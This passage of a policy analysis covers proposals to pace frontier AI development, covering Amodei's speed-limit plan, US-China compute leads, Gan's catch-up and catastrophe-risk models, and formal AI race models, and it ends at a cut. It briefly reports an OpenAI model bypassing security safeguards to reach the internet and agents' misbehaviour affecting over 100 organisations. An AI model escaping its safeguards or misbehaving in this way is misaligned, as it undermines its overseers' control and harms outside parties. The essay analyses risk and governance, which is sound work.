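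- **Global coordination.** Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as anyone can verify compliance.

Anthropic committed to the evaluators without waiting for anyone else. The Council on Foreign Relations reports that within 24 hours, leaders at OpenAI, Google and xAI had agreed that development should slow. But it also describes the companies as caught in a prisoner's dilemma, because neither Anthropic nor OpenAI wants to slow down without assurance that the other won't take advantage.

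The American government adopted something close to the first step. On 29 September President Trump and several companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. ("Super Intelligence" is the administration's name for all AI, according to the law firm Arnold & Porter in *What's In A Name?*, November 2026.) In December, Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. These commitments help outsiders check what the companies do, but don't limit how fast they may develop AI.

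Amodei wants American companies to slow down together, so that none of them falls behind the others, and wants to keep restricting China's supply of chips. In September he wrote that coordinated pacing need not sacrifice the American lead. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November, Amodei (2026) rejected a full pause as infeasible and undesirable, partly because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Amodei thinks the United States has enough of an advantage to take reasonable precautions, and that he supports the Match, AI Overwatch and Chip Security bills to restrain China by other means.

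### What Amodei proposed in November

In the second essay, Amodei asks Congress for a law with five elements: risk assessments, outside testing and audits, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI that improves AI, and pacing of the frontier in general. The speed limit is the most concrete. For 60 to 90 days after developing a significantly more capable frontier model, a company couldn't use it to improve future models. A government agency could make the wait much longer. Amodei wants to prevent what he calls full recursive self-improvement, where a model builds its successor, which builds its own successor, with no human intervention or understanding.

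Anthropic itself will wait only 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) describes the difference as a sign of commercial pressure, since investors want new models and Anthropic had gone public that month. Amodei calls the 14 days an experiment and says the wait may get longer.

Anthropic also delayed pretraining, the first stage of training, for its next generation of models by at least six weeks, from November to January. *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company is moving more than 100 technical staff to safety and security work, in addition to the dozens already moved. It has also paused the general release of new frontier models until it has better filters against misuse. Amodei called six weeks "very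 substantial" in a race where the American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic's closest rival were three months behind, six weeks would be almost half the lead.

OpenAI had also delayed training, but because of an accident. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, reports that OpenAI held back its most powerful models in September after one bypassed security safeguards and reached the internet. On the same day as Amodei's second essay, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, proposed limits, which would change over time, on how far AI should surpass human intelligence.

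### How much time the measures would buy

The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, has used its model of AI progress to estimate how much each measure would delay it. Lifland (2026) estimates the effects of the waits and of Anthropic's training delay in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*. Larsen and Dean (2026) estimate the effect of a cap on research in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*.

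| Measure | Estimated delay |
|---|---|
| Starting one pretraining run six weeks later | 2 to 3 days until dangerous capabilities |
| 14-day wait for every new model | About 2 weeks until AI fully automates AI research, 4 weeks until it can do nearly all white-collar work |
| 60- to 90-day wait for every new model | About 2 months and 3.5 to 5 months until the same two points |
| Capping research on capabilities at 15 percent of each company's computing power | About a year until AI improvement takes off |

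These figures are medians with wide uncertainty. Lifland thinks the figure for the pretraining delay is slightly too low. The figures for the longer wait are based on the generous assumption that the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model.

The six-week delay postpones dangerous AI so little because Anthropic's research continues in the meantime. Starting one training run later reduces the company's commercial lead but hardly changes when dangerous AI arrives. A waiting period has more effect because it applies to each new model. Its effect also depends on how much AI contributes to research. Working with an older model for two months hardly slows progress if the newest one adds little, but slows it a lot if the newest one does most of the research.

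The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* finds that a fixed-percentage cap on computing power provides most of its extra time while AI is still relatively weak, although that time would be more useful later, when the danger is greater and more capable AI can help with safety research.

The mathematician Olle Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, made a simpler estimate of the total delay from the 14-day wait. He supposed that six more generations of models would lead to uncontrollable AI, and that no progress would occur during the waits. That gives 84 days, about three times the AI Futures Project's longest estimate for the same wait, probably because research continues with older AI in the group's model. Häggström thinks even 84 days is hopelessly inadequate, and that Anthropic should stop whether or not its competitors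 do.

Lifland also objects that slowing down in one country can't provide enough time, because making the risk very small would take many years and the American lead over China is much shorter. Lifland therefore wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible, to gain time and show China that it is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown such as Plan A, the AI Futures Project's proposal for a verified agreement. If China were determined to race anyway, American companies would resume research as slowly as they could without losing.

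Much of this disagreement is about how long the safety research will take. Amodei thinks a year or two could make a great difference, while Lifland doubts that anyone will know with high confidence how to align superintelligent AI by then. Neither judgement has strong evidence behind it. They also use different standards. As an illustration, the AI Futures Project supposes that racing at full speed carries a 75 percent chance of an irreversible AI takeover, and that careful American regulation could reduce it to about 40 percent while keeping the United States ahead of China. That would be a large improvement, but still far above the "very small" risk Amodei believes is possible with the right choices.

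### Whether America can afford it

In a paper published by the research organisation Forethought, Parrack makes the fullest argument that the United States wouldn't lose its advantage through pacing. Pacing here means keeping frontier research below its maximum speed, for instance by capping the computing power it may use, while companies continue to sell AI. Parrack assumes that pacing is good for safety and considers only its effect on national security. The American lead in research is a few months, but Parrack considers the lead in computing power more important and estimates it at several years.

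The United States has nine times as much computing power as China, but a leading American lab has only roughly 3.5 times as much as its Chinese counterpart. Research doesn't speed up in proportion to computing power, so Parrack estimates that the American lab would do research about 1.9 times as fast if the two had equally good models.

Those two figures imply that research speed rises with roughly the square root of computing power. If so, an American lab could match its Chinese counterpart's speed with 29 percent of its research computing. If it used 57 percent, twice what the Chinese lab has, it would still go about 1.4 times as fast. It could use the rest for safety and security, or to serve customers.

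This advantage isn't quite large enough to offset the 15 percent cap. In Larsen and Dean's example, a company now uses 64 percent of its computing power to improve capabilities. A cut to 15 percent would leave an American lab with about 0.8 times the research computing of a Chinese counterpart that still used 64 percent. By the square-root rule, the American lab's research would be about 10 percent slower than its counterpart's. This is a rough inference from two separate sets of figures, and it doesn't account for Chinese labs having fewer new American models to learn from. But it suggests that mild pacing could leave the lead intact, while a cap strict enough to gain a year would gradually reduce it.

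Parrack adds that pacing might not slow the United States down much overall, because rushing causes accidents. Failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release have delayed OpenAI by weeks to months, and the company has notified more than 100 organisations of misbehaviour by its agents. This is a better argument for care than for a legal limit on pace, because companies would have a commercial reason to take care without a law if it saved them time. The case for a law is stronger where the damage falls on someone else, as it did on Hugging Face.

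Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* makes a similar argument from a tenfold advantage in computing power, and estimates that concrete safety demands would reduce it by perhaps 1 or 2 percent. This is a useful answer to people who oppose safety testing because of China, but it has little bearing on pacing, since a serious cap on research would reduce the advantage by much more than 2 percent.

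Parrack considers three ways the argument from computing power could fail. One is that China could pool its computing power while the United States couldn't. The 3.5-fold figure compares single companies. If the Chinese lab in that comparison owns less than 29 percent of China's computing power, a project that pooled all the country's computing power would have more than the American lab. The American companies together would still have far more, but they couldn't easily combine it without government help.

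The national totals look better for the United States. Parrack calculates that if China put half its computing power into research and the United States matched that amount, the United States would have about 17 times as much left for everything else as China would. If three American companies each matched China separately, the figure would be about 15, so duplication wouldn't change the conclusion much.

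Export controls could also fail while the United States was slowing down. If this halved the American advantage, a leading American lab would have 1.75 times the computing power of its Chinese counterpart and do research only about 1.3 times as fast. It would need 57 percent of its research computing to keep level, instead of 29 percent. This is a serious weakness because American policy on chip sales has reversed more than once since 2025, and it helps explain why Amodei wants stricter export controls alongside pacing. However, China would need time to install that many chips, and American companies could speed up again in the meantime if their government noticed.

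The remaining danger is that the United States misjudges its lead and falls behind by accident. The AI Futures Project expects that American companies could accelerate if Chinese dominance looked imminent. But estimates of China's lag already differ by several months for models anyone can test, and they would miss a secret project. Parrack argues that if the United States lost its research lead but had AI of about the same quality, it could still run nine times as many AI workers, including several defenders for every Chinese attacker. That would help if China drew level, but much less if China got well ahead. A few months' lead could put China that far ahead when AI is improving very quickly, which is also when slowing down would do the most for safety.

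### Objections from Washington and from China

President Trump responded to the September essay with social media posts about winning. Leavy (2026), in *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, thought his instincts were right. The objection that slowing down helps China has some force if pacing narrows the American lead, and Parrack's argument answers it only while the advantage in chips lasts.

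It may be losing influence in Washington, though. Trump signed the Accord two weeks later. Leicht (2026) writes in *Putting Pacing Into Practice* that Congress and the executive branch could soon be willing to restrain AI progress even without a deal with China, because they find its speed alarming and consider the US lead large enough.

In China, Fudan University questioned Anthropic's motives. The company made its June appeal for a slowdown days after it reportedly filed to sell shares at a valuation of nearly a trillion dollars. The timing doesn't show that the warning was insincere. Slowing down would be an unlikely way to raise a share price, and AI shares fell after the September essay.

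The plan's treatment of chips gives Chinese officials a stronger reason to be suspicious. Under the plan, China would cooperate on safety while the United States tries to keep it short of computing power. In a policy paper about where the two countries might stand in 2028, Anthropic argued that America and its allies mainly have to avoid squandering their advantage and making it easier for the Chinese Communist Party to catch up. Chinese officials who read both documents could reasonably conclude that pacing is a form of containment and that agreeing to it would mean accepting second place permanently.

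In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) agrees that America can't simply stop while China continues, but says Amodei asserts the danger of a Chinese lead more than he demonstrates it. Bauschard asks how a slightly better model would turn into military domination when factories, energy and alliances also matter. If AI becomes powerful enough to make all of those irrelevant, Bauschard also asks why anyone should assume that the United States will still control its own AI. The second question is difficult for Amodei because he thinks loss of control is a real possibility. It weakens the case for taking large risks to prevent a Chinese lead, though it doesn't make such a lead harmless.

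### How many American developers would remain

The rules could also change how many American companies stay at the frontier. Leicht divides pacing into limits on inputs such as computing power, safety standards that companies must meet before they continue, and limits on how much progress they may make at a time. Each would affect the number of companies differently.

The AI Futures Project points out that a limit on computing power would apply to all frontier companies equally, and so would give the government no way to single out a company it disliked. Equal treatment wouldn't necessarily bring the companies level, however. Suppose that three companies have 100, 50 and 20 units of computing power:

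| | Company A | Company B | Company C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research computing at 64 percent of the total | 64 | 32 | 13 |
| With a cap of 15 percent | 15 | 7.5 | 3 |
| With a cap of 10 units each | 10 | 10 | 10 |

With the percentage cap, A still has five times as much research computing as C, so by the square-root rule its research would still be a little over twice as fast. Only the cap in absolute units lets C match A, and only if C spends half its computing power on research. Larsen and Dean propose a percentage cap, which would slow the whole field without directly changing the order.

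It could still favour some companies indirectly. Companies would use some of the computing power they can't use for research to serve customers. The company with the most popular products would then gain revenue, buy more chips and get a larger research allowance under the same percentage. Mark Zuckerberg has suggested that Meta might move computing power from research to serving customers. Leicht says cynics will note that Meta is better at deploying mediocre products than at research breakthroughs.

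Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, suggests limiting research to 10 percent of what it used at the end of 2026 as one option. If regulators based each company's limit on its own past spending, the current ranking of companies would be locked in. A company founded in 2027 would have no past spending, so it couldn't do frontier research unless the law gave it an allowance.

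Waiting periods would probably help followers more. Anthropic's 14 days apply to models that advance the frontier, and Amodei's proposed law covers models with significantly greater capabilities. The literal wording of both covers a company that pulls ahead but not one that is catching up. If the leader has to wait 90 days before using its new model for research, and an exempt rival reaches the same capability 90 days later, both companies can start using equally good AI for research on the same day. The leader keeps its better product, but it can't use its lead to accelerate. This is an inference from the wording. A law that made every company wait after each new model would preserve the leader's head start.

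Shared research would also narrow the gap between companies. The AI Futures Project wants companies to spend perhaps 25 percent of their computing power on safety research and publish nearly all the results. Publication is meant to discourage them from disguising ordinary research as safety work, because their competitors would also benefit. Any useful discovery they published would reach every other company, including those in China.

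The charge of protecting incumbents is most convincing when applied to safety standards. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that unregulated competition is dangerous, but asks whether the industry should police itself when the man proposing the rules runs the winning company. Westover worries that nobody yet knows how to show that a dangerously capable model is safe. Auditors would have to rely on judgement, and might treat companies differently for reasons unrelated to safety. A large company that already had good relations with its auditors would presumably do better than a newcomer.

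The direct costs of compliance matter less at the frontier. Risk assessments, embedded evaluators and audited records of computing power would be a heavy burden for a small firm, but a company that can spend billions of dollars on a training run can afford them. Amodei has long said that he wants lighter rules for small companies that aren't at the frontier, as Lawfare noted in discussing an earlier essay. Lighter rules would protect small firms until they got close to the leaders, when they would face the full requirements just as their training costs were rising fastest.

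The rules might even preserve competition if the alternative was a harsher intervention. Leicht warns that alarmed politicians with no workable plan for pacing may simply shut down a lab or two, and that the techno-optimist's worst case is a crackdown close to nationalisation. Moderate pacing would leave more companies in business than either. Compared with no intervention, though, it seems more likely to keep the existing leaders close together than to add new ones. Waiting periods would limit how far any leader could pull ahead, but a newcomer would still need enough money and chips to catch up.

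## A model of what happens when the leader halts or slows

Whether American companies can slow down and keep their lead depends partly on how fast Chinese companies would progress with less to copy. The AI Futures Project estimates that the American lead is four to eight months, but that China would need about a year to catch up after an American halt because much of its progress comes from American models and methods. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, the economist Gan (2026) turns this reasoning into an equation, mainly to study how long an agreement between two countries could last, but it also covers a leader that slows down alone.

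### The follower's speed

In Gan's model the follower advances in two ways:

follower's speed = a + δG

The first part, *a*, is the follower's own research. The second is diffusion, which closes a fixed share *δ* of the capability gap *G* each month. tilmanr and Schaeffer divide capability into home-grown and derived in roughly the same way, but smuggled American chips belong in *a* because they keep working after a halt.

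Suppose the leader halts. The gap then shrinks each month by the follower's speed. But the follower also has less and less left to copy, so its speed falls exponentially, at the rate *δ*. It draws level when diffusion has stopped and only *a* remains. If *T* is the catch-up time, then (a + δG)e^(−δT) = a, which gives

T = ln(1 + δG/a) / δ.

If the leader slows to a steady speed *v* instead, it adds *v* to the gap each month while the follower takes away a + δG. These balance at

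resting gap = (v − a) / δ.

The gap moves towards this value wherever it starts. If *v* is less than *a*, the resting gap is negative, so the follower eventually overtakes the leader unless the leader finishes the transition first.

### A worked case

If we measure capability in months of the leader's full-speed progress, the leader's full speed is 1. A follower six months behind, with *a* = 0.206 and *δ* = 0.132, has a speed of 0.206 + 0.132 × 6, or almost exactly 1, so it keeps pace with the leader. About four-fifths of its progress (the 0.132 × 6 term) comes from diffusion.

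If the leader halts, the follower needs about 12 months to catch up, not six. It closes 4.1 of the gap in the first six months and the remaining 1.9 in the next six. These values of *a* and *δ* reproduce the AI Futures Project's estimate, so the 12 months is not a finding. The equation adds how the gap closes over that time, and what happens if the leader slows without stopping.

If the leader slows to half speed, the capability gap eventually settles near 2.2, though it is still about 3 after a year. A half-speed leader takes about 4.5 months to cover a gap of 2.2, so the calendar lag falls by only a quarter while the capability gap falls by almost two-thirds. The smaller gap also leaves the leader less room to stop later, since the follower could then catch up in under seven months.

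Without diffusion, the same follower would fall further behind even a half-speed leader, by about 0.3 each month. A follower with the same lag that had kept pace entirely through its own research would catch a halted leader in six months and a half-speed leader in 12. The effect of a slowdown therefore depends on how the follower had kept pace, as well as on how far behind it is.

Leading American companies are closer to this second kind of follower, since they have plenty of computing power and are rarely more than a few months apart. Lawfare quotes Anthropic's view that a unilateral pause by one lab "would change who the front-runner is". This view is probably right for one lab among several, but less so for a country whose main rival copies a lot.

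It also matters when the leader slows. Here are three ways to lose six months of progress over a year:

| How the leader spends the year | Gap at the end |
|---|---|
| Six-month halt, then full speed | 4.1 |
| Half speed throughout | 3.0 |
| Full speed, then a six-month halt | 1.9 |

The leader gets equally far in all three cases. After an early halt, the leader has time to pull away again, because a follower that has nearly caught up has little to copy and must rely on its own slower research. If the transition began at the end of that year, the late halt would leave the leader and follower closest together. This is a drawback of slowing down late for people who also want to keep a clear leader.

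### Adding a second follower

Gan models only one follower. Adding a second, weaker one shows how a halt affects the number of developers near the frontier. This follower starts 12 months behind, with *a* = 0.16 and *δ* = 0.07. These numbers are invented for illustration and chosen so that it also keeps pace at first. The table shows how far each follower is behind the leader, again in months of full-speed progress.

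| | First follower | Second follower |
|---|---|---|
| Before the halt | 6 | 12 |
| After a 6-month halt | 1.9 | 7.1 |
| After a 12-month halt | Level | 3.9 |
| After a long period at half speed | 2.2 | 4.9 |

The leader starts six months ahead of everyone else. After a 12-month halt, three developers are within four months of progress of one another. The second follower would need about 26 months to catch up, or possibly less if it could also learn from the first follower, as American companies already learn from Chinese open-weight models.

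If the leader returns to full speed, the gaps grow back towards six and 12. A halt could therefore have a large effect on the number of contenders if it ends just before the transition, but may have none if it ends years earlier. In a real halt, the followers might not fall back as they do in the model, since a company that has caught up can attract more customers and investment and do more research of its own.

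### How good are the inputs?

Gan also fits a more realistic version of the model, in which research speeds up over time. The modeled period begins when AI fully automates the engineering work of building AI and ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field, 18 months later at full speed. Computing power doubles every six months, and quadrupling it doubles the speed of research. The best AI at the end makes research ten times as fast as at the beginning. The leader therefore spends about 15 months on the first half of the capability scale and three on the second.

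In this version, diffusion supplies 81 percent of the follower's initial progress. Gan calculated this figure from two AI Futures Project estimates, a lag of about six months and a catch-up time of a year, rather than by measuring how much China copies. With the same catch-up time, the constant-speed formula gives 94 percent for a four-month lag and 58 percent for an eight-month lag. A high diffusion share also can't confirm that China relies heavily on American work, because the AI Futures Project arrived at a catch-up time of a year by thinking that it did.

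If the share is lower, the follower catches up sooner. Gan tries several values while keeping the six-month lag:

| Share of initial progress from diffusion | Catch-up time |
|---|---|
| 81 percent | 12 months |
| 61 percent | 9.1 months |
| 41 percent | 7.6 months |
| None | 6 months |

People who think distillation matters less than Washington believes, such as Beren, therefore have more reason to worry about an American halt.

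Computing power offers a rough independent check. In Gan's main scenario, the follower does only as much of its own research as 1.7 percent of the leader's computing power would support. Parrack's estimates imply about 29 percent for a leading Chinese lab and 11 percent for China as a whole. By the square-root rule, those shares would support 53 and 33 percent of the leader's speed, respectively. Under the simple formula, a follower six months behind would then catch up in eight or ten months instead of 12. At 53 percent, the follower would also overtake a half-speed leader, but only after almost three years.

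Chinese labs may get less out of their chips than this comparison suggests. Epoch AI thinks the richest labs probably have the best researchers, and reports that OpenAI and Anthropic pay early-career employees about twice as much as DeepSeek, after adjusting for living costs. If so, *a* would be smaller and the catch-up time longer.

The equation also leaves out the time copying takes. Epoch AI gives the example of AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, which a small academic team came close to reproducing within seven months. If copying takes three months and the mix of copying and own research is otherwise the same, the follower in the worked case continues at full speed for the first three months of a halt and catches up six months later, nine months after the halt began.

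If the lag is nine months rather than six, which Ahmed reports as possible, the same mix of copying and independent research would take about 18 months to close it. Someone who stole the leader's newest model could close the whole gap almost immediately. A government that planned a halt around the 12-month estimate could easily be wrong by several months in either direction.

### Cutting the follower off

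The leader's government can try to lengthen the catch-up time by restricting chips, which lowers *a*, or by blocking distillation and theft, which lowers *δ*. For a follower like the one in the worked case, lowering either *a* or *δ* by 10 percent adds about 0.6 months.

Larger changes in Gan's full model delay the follower more. Cutting the follower's own research speed by a quarter raises the catch-up time from 12 to 13.5 months, while halving diffusion raises it to 14.9. These changes aren't equally difficult, and Gan doesn't estimate what they would cost or whether they are feasible. Halving diffusion might be very hard if diffusion happens mostly through published papers and people changing jobs.

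Gan assumes that the gap is unchanged when the restrictions begin. In the constant-speed case, halving diffusion on the day of the halt raises the catch-up time to about 16 months. If the leader halved diffusion long before the halt and kept advancing at full speed until then, the gap would widen towards 12 months and the catch-up time would rise towards 24. This favours restricting diffusion early, unless the follower uses the extra time to develop substitutes.

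### What happens after the leader restarts

Computing power keeps growing during a halt, which helps both sides. Gan (2026) points out in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* that a leader that waits a year has four times as much computing power. An eighth of it is then enough for the research that would have taken half at full speed, and the leader can devote much of the rest to safety. In one scenario, a plan of this kind leaves an 8 percent chance of catastrophe, compared with 75 percent at full speed. But the paper treats the rival only as a deadline for the leader, so the 8 percent leaves out any danger from the rival's own AI.

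A leader worried about its rival might go back to using half its computing power for research. It would then restart at twice its original speed. The equations of Gan's full model can be used to quantify this overhang argument. They imply that a 12-month halt followed by such a restart delays the end of the transition by only about five months, because the transition itself takes about 11 months instead of 18.

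The halt also makes the start of the transition more multipolar but, if anything, makes the end slightly less so. The two countries are level at the restart. But in a month-by-month run of the equations, the follower has covered only about 30 percent of the capability scale when the leader finishes, compared with about 35 percent if nobody had halted.

That result depends heavily on how weak the follower is in Gan's scenario. Its research runs at 13 percent of the leader's speed when both have equally good AI. A follower with much more computing power would stay closer to the leader. The result also requires that the leader's government let the leader race after a year of restraint, and that the leader keep building data centres throughout.

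### The danger to everyone

Gan adds a risk of catastrophic failure or loss of control over AI. Some of the risk comes from using powerful AI, and the rest comes from training more powerful AI. Safety research reduces both. Gan takes the 75 percent risk for a leader at full speed from an example by the AI Futures Project, so the comparisons between policies are more informative than the percentages.

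The follower keeps racing in every case below. The first column of results assumes that the danger ends for everyone when the first country completes the transition. The second assumes that both countries complete it.

| What the leader does | Risk if the first arrival ends the danger | Risk if both finish |
|---|---|---|
| Races at full speed | 80% | 99% |
| Halts for 12 months and does safety research | 29% | 94% |
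| Halts for 12 months and serves customers | 71% | 96% |
| Uses 5% of its computing power to improve AI and 25% for safety | 41% | 86% |
| Does its research with older AI | 87% | 97% |
| Keeps its monthly risk under a ceiling | 97% | 99% |

The halt does little by itself to reduce risk. The risk falls by 51 points if the leader uses the freed computing power for safety research, but by only nine if the leader uses it to serve customers. The 51-point reduction would be smaller if safety research were less productive than Gan assumes.

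The last two rows show how a rule that makes sense for one country can increase the danger to the world. With no rival, doing research with older AI would lower the leader's own risk from 75 to 68 percent, and the monthly ceiling would lower it to 65 percent. With a rival, both rules raise the global risk above that of an open race, because they slow the leader most near the end, when AI is most capable, and the follower catches up then. Under the ceiling, the follower's contribution to the global risk rises from 13 to 47 percentage points.

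A fixed limit on research puts more of the delay early on, which the AI Futures Project considered a drawback. In Gan's model, this early delay is an advantage because the follower has less opportunity to catch up at the most dangerous stage.

How strict the limit can be again depends on the follower. In Gan's scenario the leader could cut research from half of its computing power to 0.85 percent and still finish just ahead, after almost four years. If the follower had 29 percent of the leader's computing power, used it equally well and put half of it into research, the leader would need to spend about 14 percent to be sure of staying in front. The 5 percent limit would then risk giving away the lead. (Gan's separate model of competing domestic labs favours an even lower share, but it leaves out foreign rivals.)

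A slower transition weakens the case for halting alone. When Gan doubles the transition's length to 36 months, the leader does best to wait until about month 15 to halt, and the global risk is 49 percent instead of 29 percent.

In Gan's model, several holders of advanced AI are more dangerous than one largely because of its assumptions. The follower is an additional source of catastrophe and learns about safety half as fast as the leader does at full speed. The risk calculation also leaves out any ways the two countries might restrain each other or help each other detect a failure. The model is therefore better evidence about how a halt or slowdown by the leader changes the gap between them than about whether one holder is safer than several.

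The assumption that the first arrival ends the danger matters even more. It requires the winner to stop its rival's AI from causing a catastrophe, for example through what Gan calls a defensive intervention. This is close to assuming that the winner gains a decisive strategic advantage and uses it well. But Lawfare argues that "there is no finish line in an AI arms race" short of conquering a peaceful competitor. If that is right, the second column applies, and a year's halt lowers the risk only from 99 to 94 percent.

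The follower's own safety work then makes a much bigger difference. If its safety research were as productive as the leader's baseline, the risk after the leader's halt would be 62 percent instead of 94. If it kept its weaker programme but adopted half of the leader's safety progress, the risk would fall to 47 percent. So a leader that kept all its research secret to protect its lead could make the world less safe, unless it found a way to share its safety work without revealing how to build better AI.

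## Race models: do more developers mean more danger?

Gan's model of a halt assumes that the follower's speed and caution don't depend on what the leader does. Real developers would probably adjust both in response to their rivals. Researchers have built formal models of such races since 2013, and in most of them, adding developers increases the danger. Their results differ more on what would make developers hold back.

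### Trading safety for speed

In *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman imagine *n* teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, a random number between 0 and *μ*, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (full precautions). Its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score builds the AI. That team's project succeeds with probability *s* and otherwise ends in disaster.

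A team gets a payoff of 1 if it succeeds, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − *e* if another team succeeds. The number *e* measures enmity between teams. When *e* is 0, a team doesn't care who wins, and when *e* is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

The value of *μ* determines how much skill matters compared with taking risks. If *μ* is large, teams usually differ so much in skill that dropping precautions rarely changes who wins. If *μ* is close to zero, the team that takes the fewest precautions wins, so no team takes any.

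Suppose first that no team knows how capable anyone is, including itself. They all choose the same safety level, and each wins with probability 1/*n*. A team that lowers its safety by a small amount *ε* raises its chance of winning by *ε*/*μ*, and winning is worth *se* more to it than a rival's success. But it also adds a risk of disaster of *ε* in the cases where it would have won anyway, which costs it *ε*/*n*. The gain and the cost balance when

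s = μ / (en).

The number of teams and their enmity appear only as a product, so halving one has exactly the same effect as halving the other.

Now suppose every team knows everyone's capability, and the best team is ahead of the second by a gap *Δ*. If the leader chooses safety level *s*, the second team could win by choosing *s* − *Δ*, which would also be its payoff. If it lets the leader win, it gets *s*(1 − *e*). The leader therefore has to lower its safety until overtaking it is no longer worthwhile, which happens at *s* = *Δ*/*e*.

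With *e* = 1, a leader runs a 40 percent risk of disaster when it is 0.6 ahead and a 70 percent risk when it is 0.3 ahead. So a slowdown that let the second team halve the gap would make the race more dangerous even if the number of teams stayed the same.

In the remaining case, each team knows only its own capability. The table gives the results for all three cases, where *k* = *en* − *e* + 1 and safety is at most 1.

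| What teams know | Winner's safety | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | μ/(en) | 1 − μ/(en), or zero if μ ≥ en |
| Their own capability | c/k | 1 − nμ/((n + 1)k) if μ < k; otherwise kⁿ/((n + 1)μⁿ) |
| Everyone's capability | Δ/e | 1 − μ/(e(n + 1)) if μ < e; otherwise add (μ − e)ⁿ⁺¹/(e(n + 1)μⁿ) |

With *μ* = 2, these formulas give the following chances of disaster:

| What teams know | Two teams, e = 1 | Five teams, e = 1 | Two teams, e = 0.5 | Five teams, e = 0.5 |
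|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0% | 60% | 0% | 20% |
| Their own capability | 33% | 67% | 19% | 44% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% | 23% | 45% |

In this model, more teams, more enmity and more information usually raise the risk. But when teams know only their own capability and skill matters a lot, adding teams makes the race safer, because only weak teams take risks and the best of five teams is rarely weak. With *e* = 0.5 and *μ* = 5, the risk falls from 3 percent for two teams to 1.3 percent for five.

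Knowing rivals' capabilities can also lower the risk when capability matters little and enmity is low. With two teams, and with enmity (*e*) and the importance of capability (*μ*) both at 0.5, the risk is 78 percent if teams know only their own capability and 67 percent if they know everyone's.

In this model even the smallest advantage decides the race. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2024), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, instead let the team that is behind win sometimes, and find that races are usually more dangerous when small leads count for more. They also find that states compete less when they learn they are far apart and harder when they learn they are close. A slowdown that lets followers catch up would make states more likely to discover that they are close.

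Armstrong and colleagues' model also makes monopoly look safer than it would be. In the model, a team without rivals has no reason to skimp on safety, so it takes full precautions and never causes a disaster. But a real developer with no competitors could be careful and still cause one because it didn't know how to make its AI safe.

### Three labs competing for a market

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) allows for that kind of failure. It uses the same 18-month transition as Gan's model of a halt, but the competitors are labs in one country with equal computing power. Each lab chooses how much of its computing power to use to make AI more capable. The labs compete for a commercial prize, and arriving a year before a rival multiplies a lab's odds of beating that rival by 2.5. A catastrophe at any lab wipes out the value of all of them.

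A lab accepts another month of delay only if the month reduces the total hazard by more than a certain amount, which Gan calls a hurdle:

hurdle = Nr + κ(N − 1)π.

Here *N* is the number of labs, *r* is the monthly discount rate, *κ* measures how much a head start improves a lab's odds, and *π* is the prize's share of everything the labs stand to gain. With three labs, the hurdle is about 8.3 percent a month. Under a rule that slows every lab equally, the hurdle is *r*, or 0.25 percent a month.

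The difference has two causes. A lab that slows down alone removes only a third of the industry's hazard but bears the full loss from its own delay, so the first term is *Nr* instead of *r*. It also gives its rivals a better chance at the prize, which accounts for 7.5 of the 8.3 points. A common rule avoids this second loss because it doesn't change any lab's chance of winning.

| | Computing power spent on capability research | Length of transition | Chance of catastrophe |
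|---|---|---|---|
| Four or five labs racing | 95% | 15 months | 81% |
| Three labs racing | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Two labs racing | 11% | 28 months | 53% |
| Three labs, head start half as valuable | 8% | 29 months | 49% |
| Three labs, prize independent of speed | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule, at most 12 months' delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |
| Common rule, no limit on delay | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

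As in the model of a halt, Gan assumes the 75 percent risk from racing. Gan also chose *κ* so that three labs would spend half their computing power on research. If racing carries a 25 percent risk instead, a common rule lowers it to about 4 percent, so coordination still helps a lot, but there is less danger to remove.

The 69-month transition would take over four years longer than the race, which is possible in the model because it has no foreign rival. If American labs had about a year before China caught up, the row with a 12-month limit would be more relevant, and the risk there is still 47 percent.

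Spending more on safety doesn't remove the pressure to race. If every lab had to spend 25 percent of its computing power on safety instead of 5 percent, the risk from racing would fall to 54 percent. The labs would respond by putting all their remaining computing power into capability research, which would offset some of the benefit. With the same safety spending, a common rule would lower the risk to 4.1 percent. Gan concludes that the White House Accord wouldn't slow the race because it doesn't limit speed.

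One lab's restraint reduces the risk less than that lab's share of the industry might suggest. If one of the three labs adopts the very low research share that a common rule would set, the other two cut theirs only from 50 to 35 percent. This lowers the risk to 57 percent, achieving about a quarter of the reduction that a common rule would.

In these figures, adding a lab raises the risk only by making every lab race harder. Gan assumes that the industry's total hazard at a given speed is the same however many labs there are, which leaves out Stein-Perlman's worry that each additional lab is another that might cause a catastrophe. When Gan instead gives each lab a fixed hazard of its own, each lab may do less research once there are more than three, but the total risk still rises with each lab added, from one to five.

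### Fewer racers or a smaller prize

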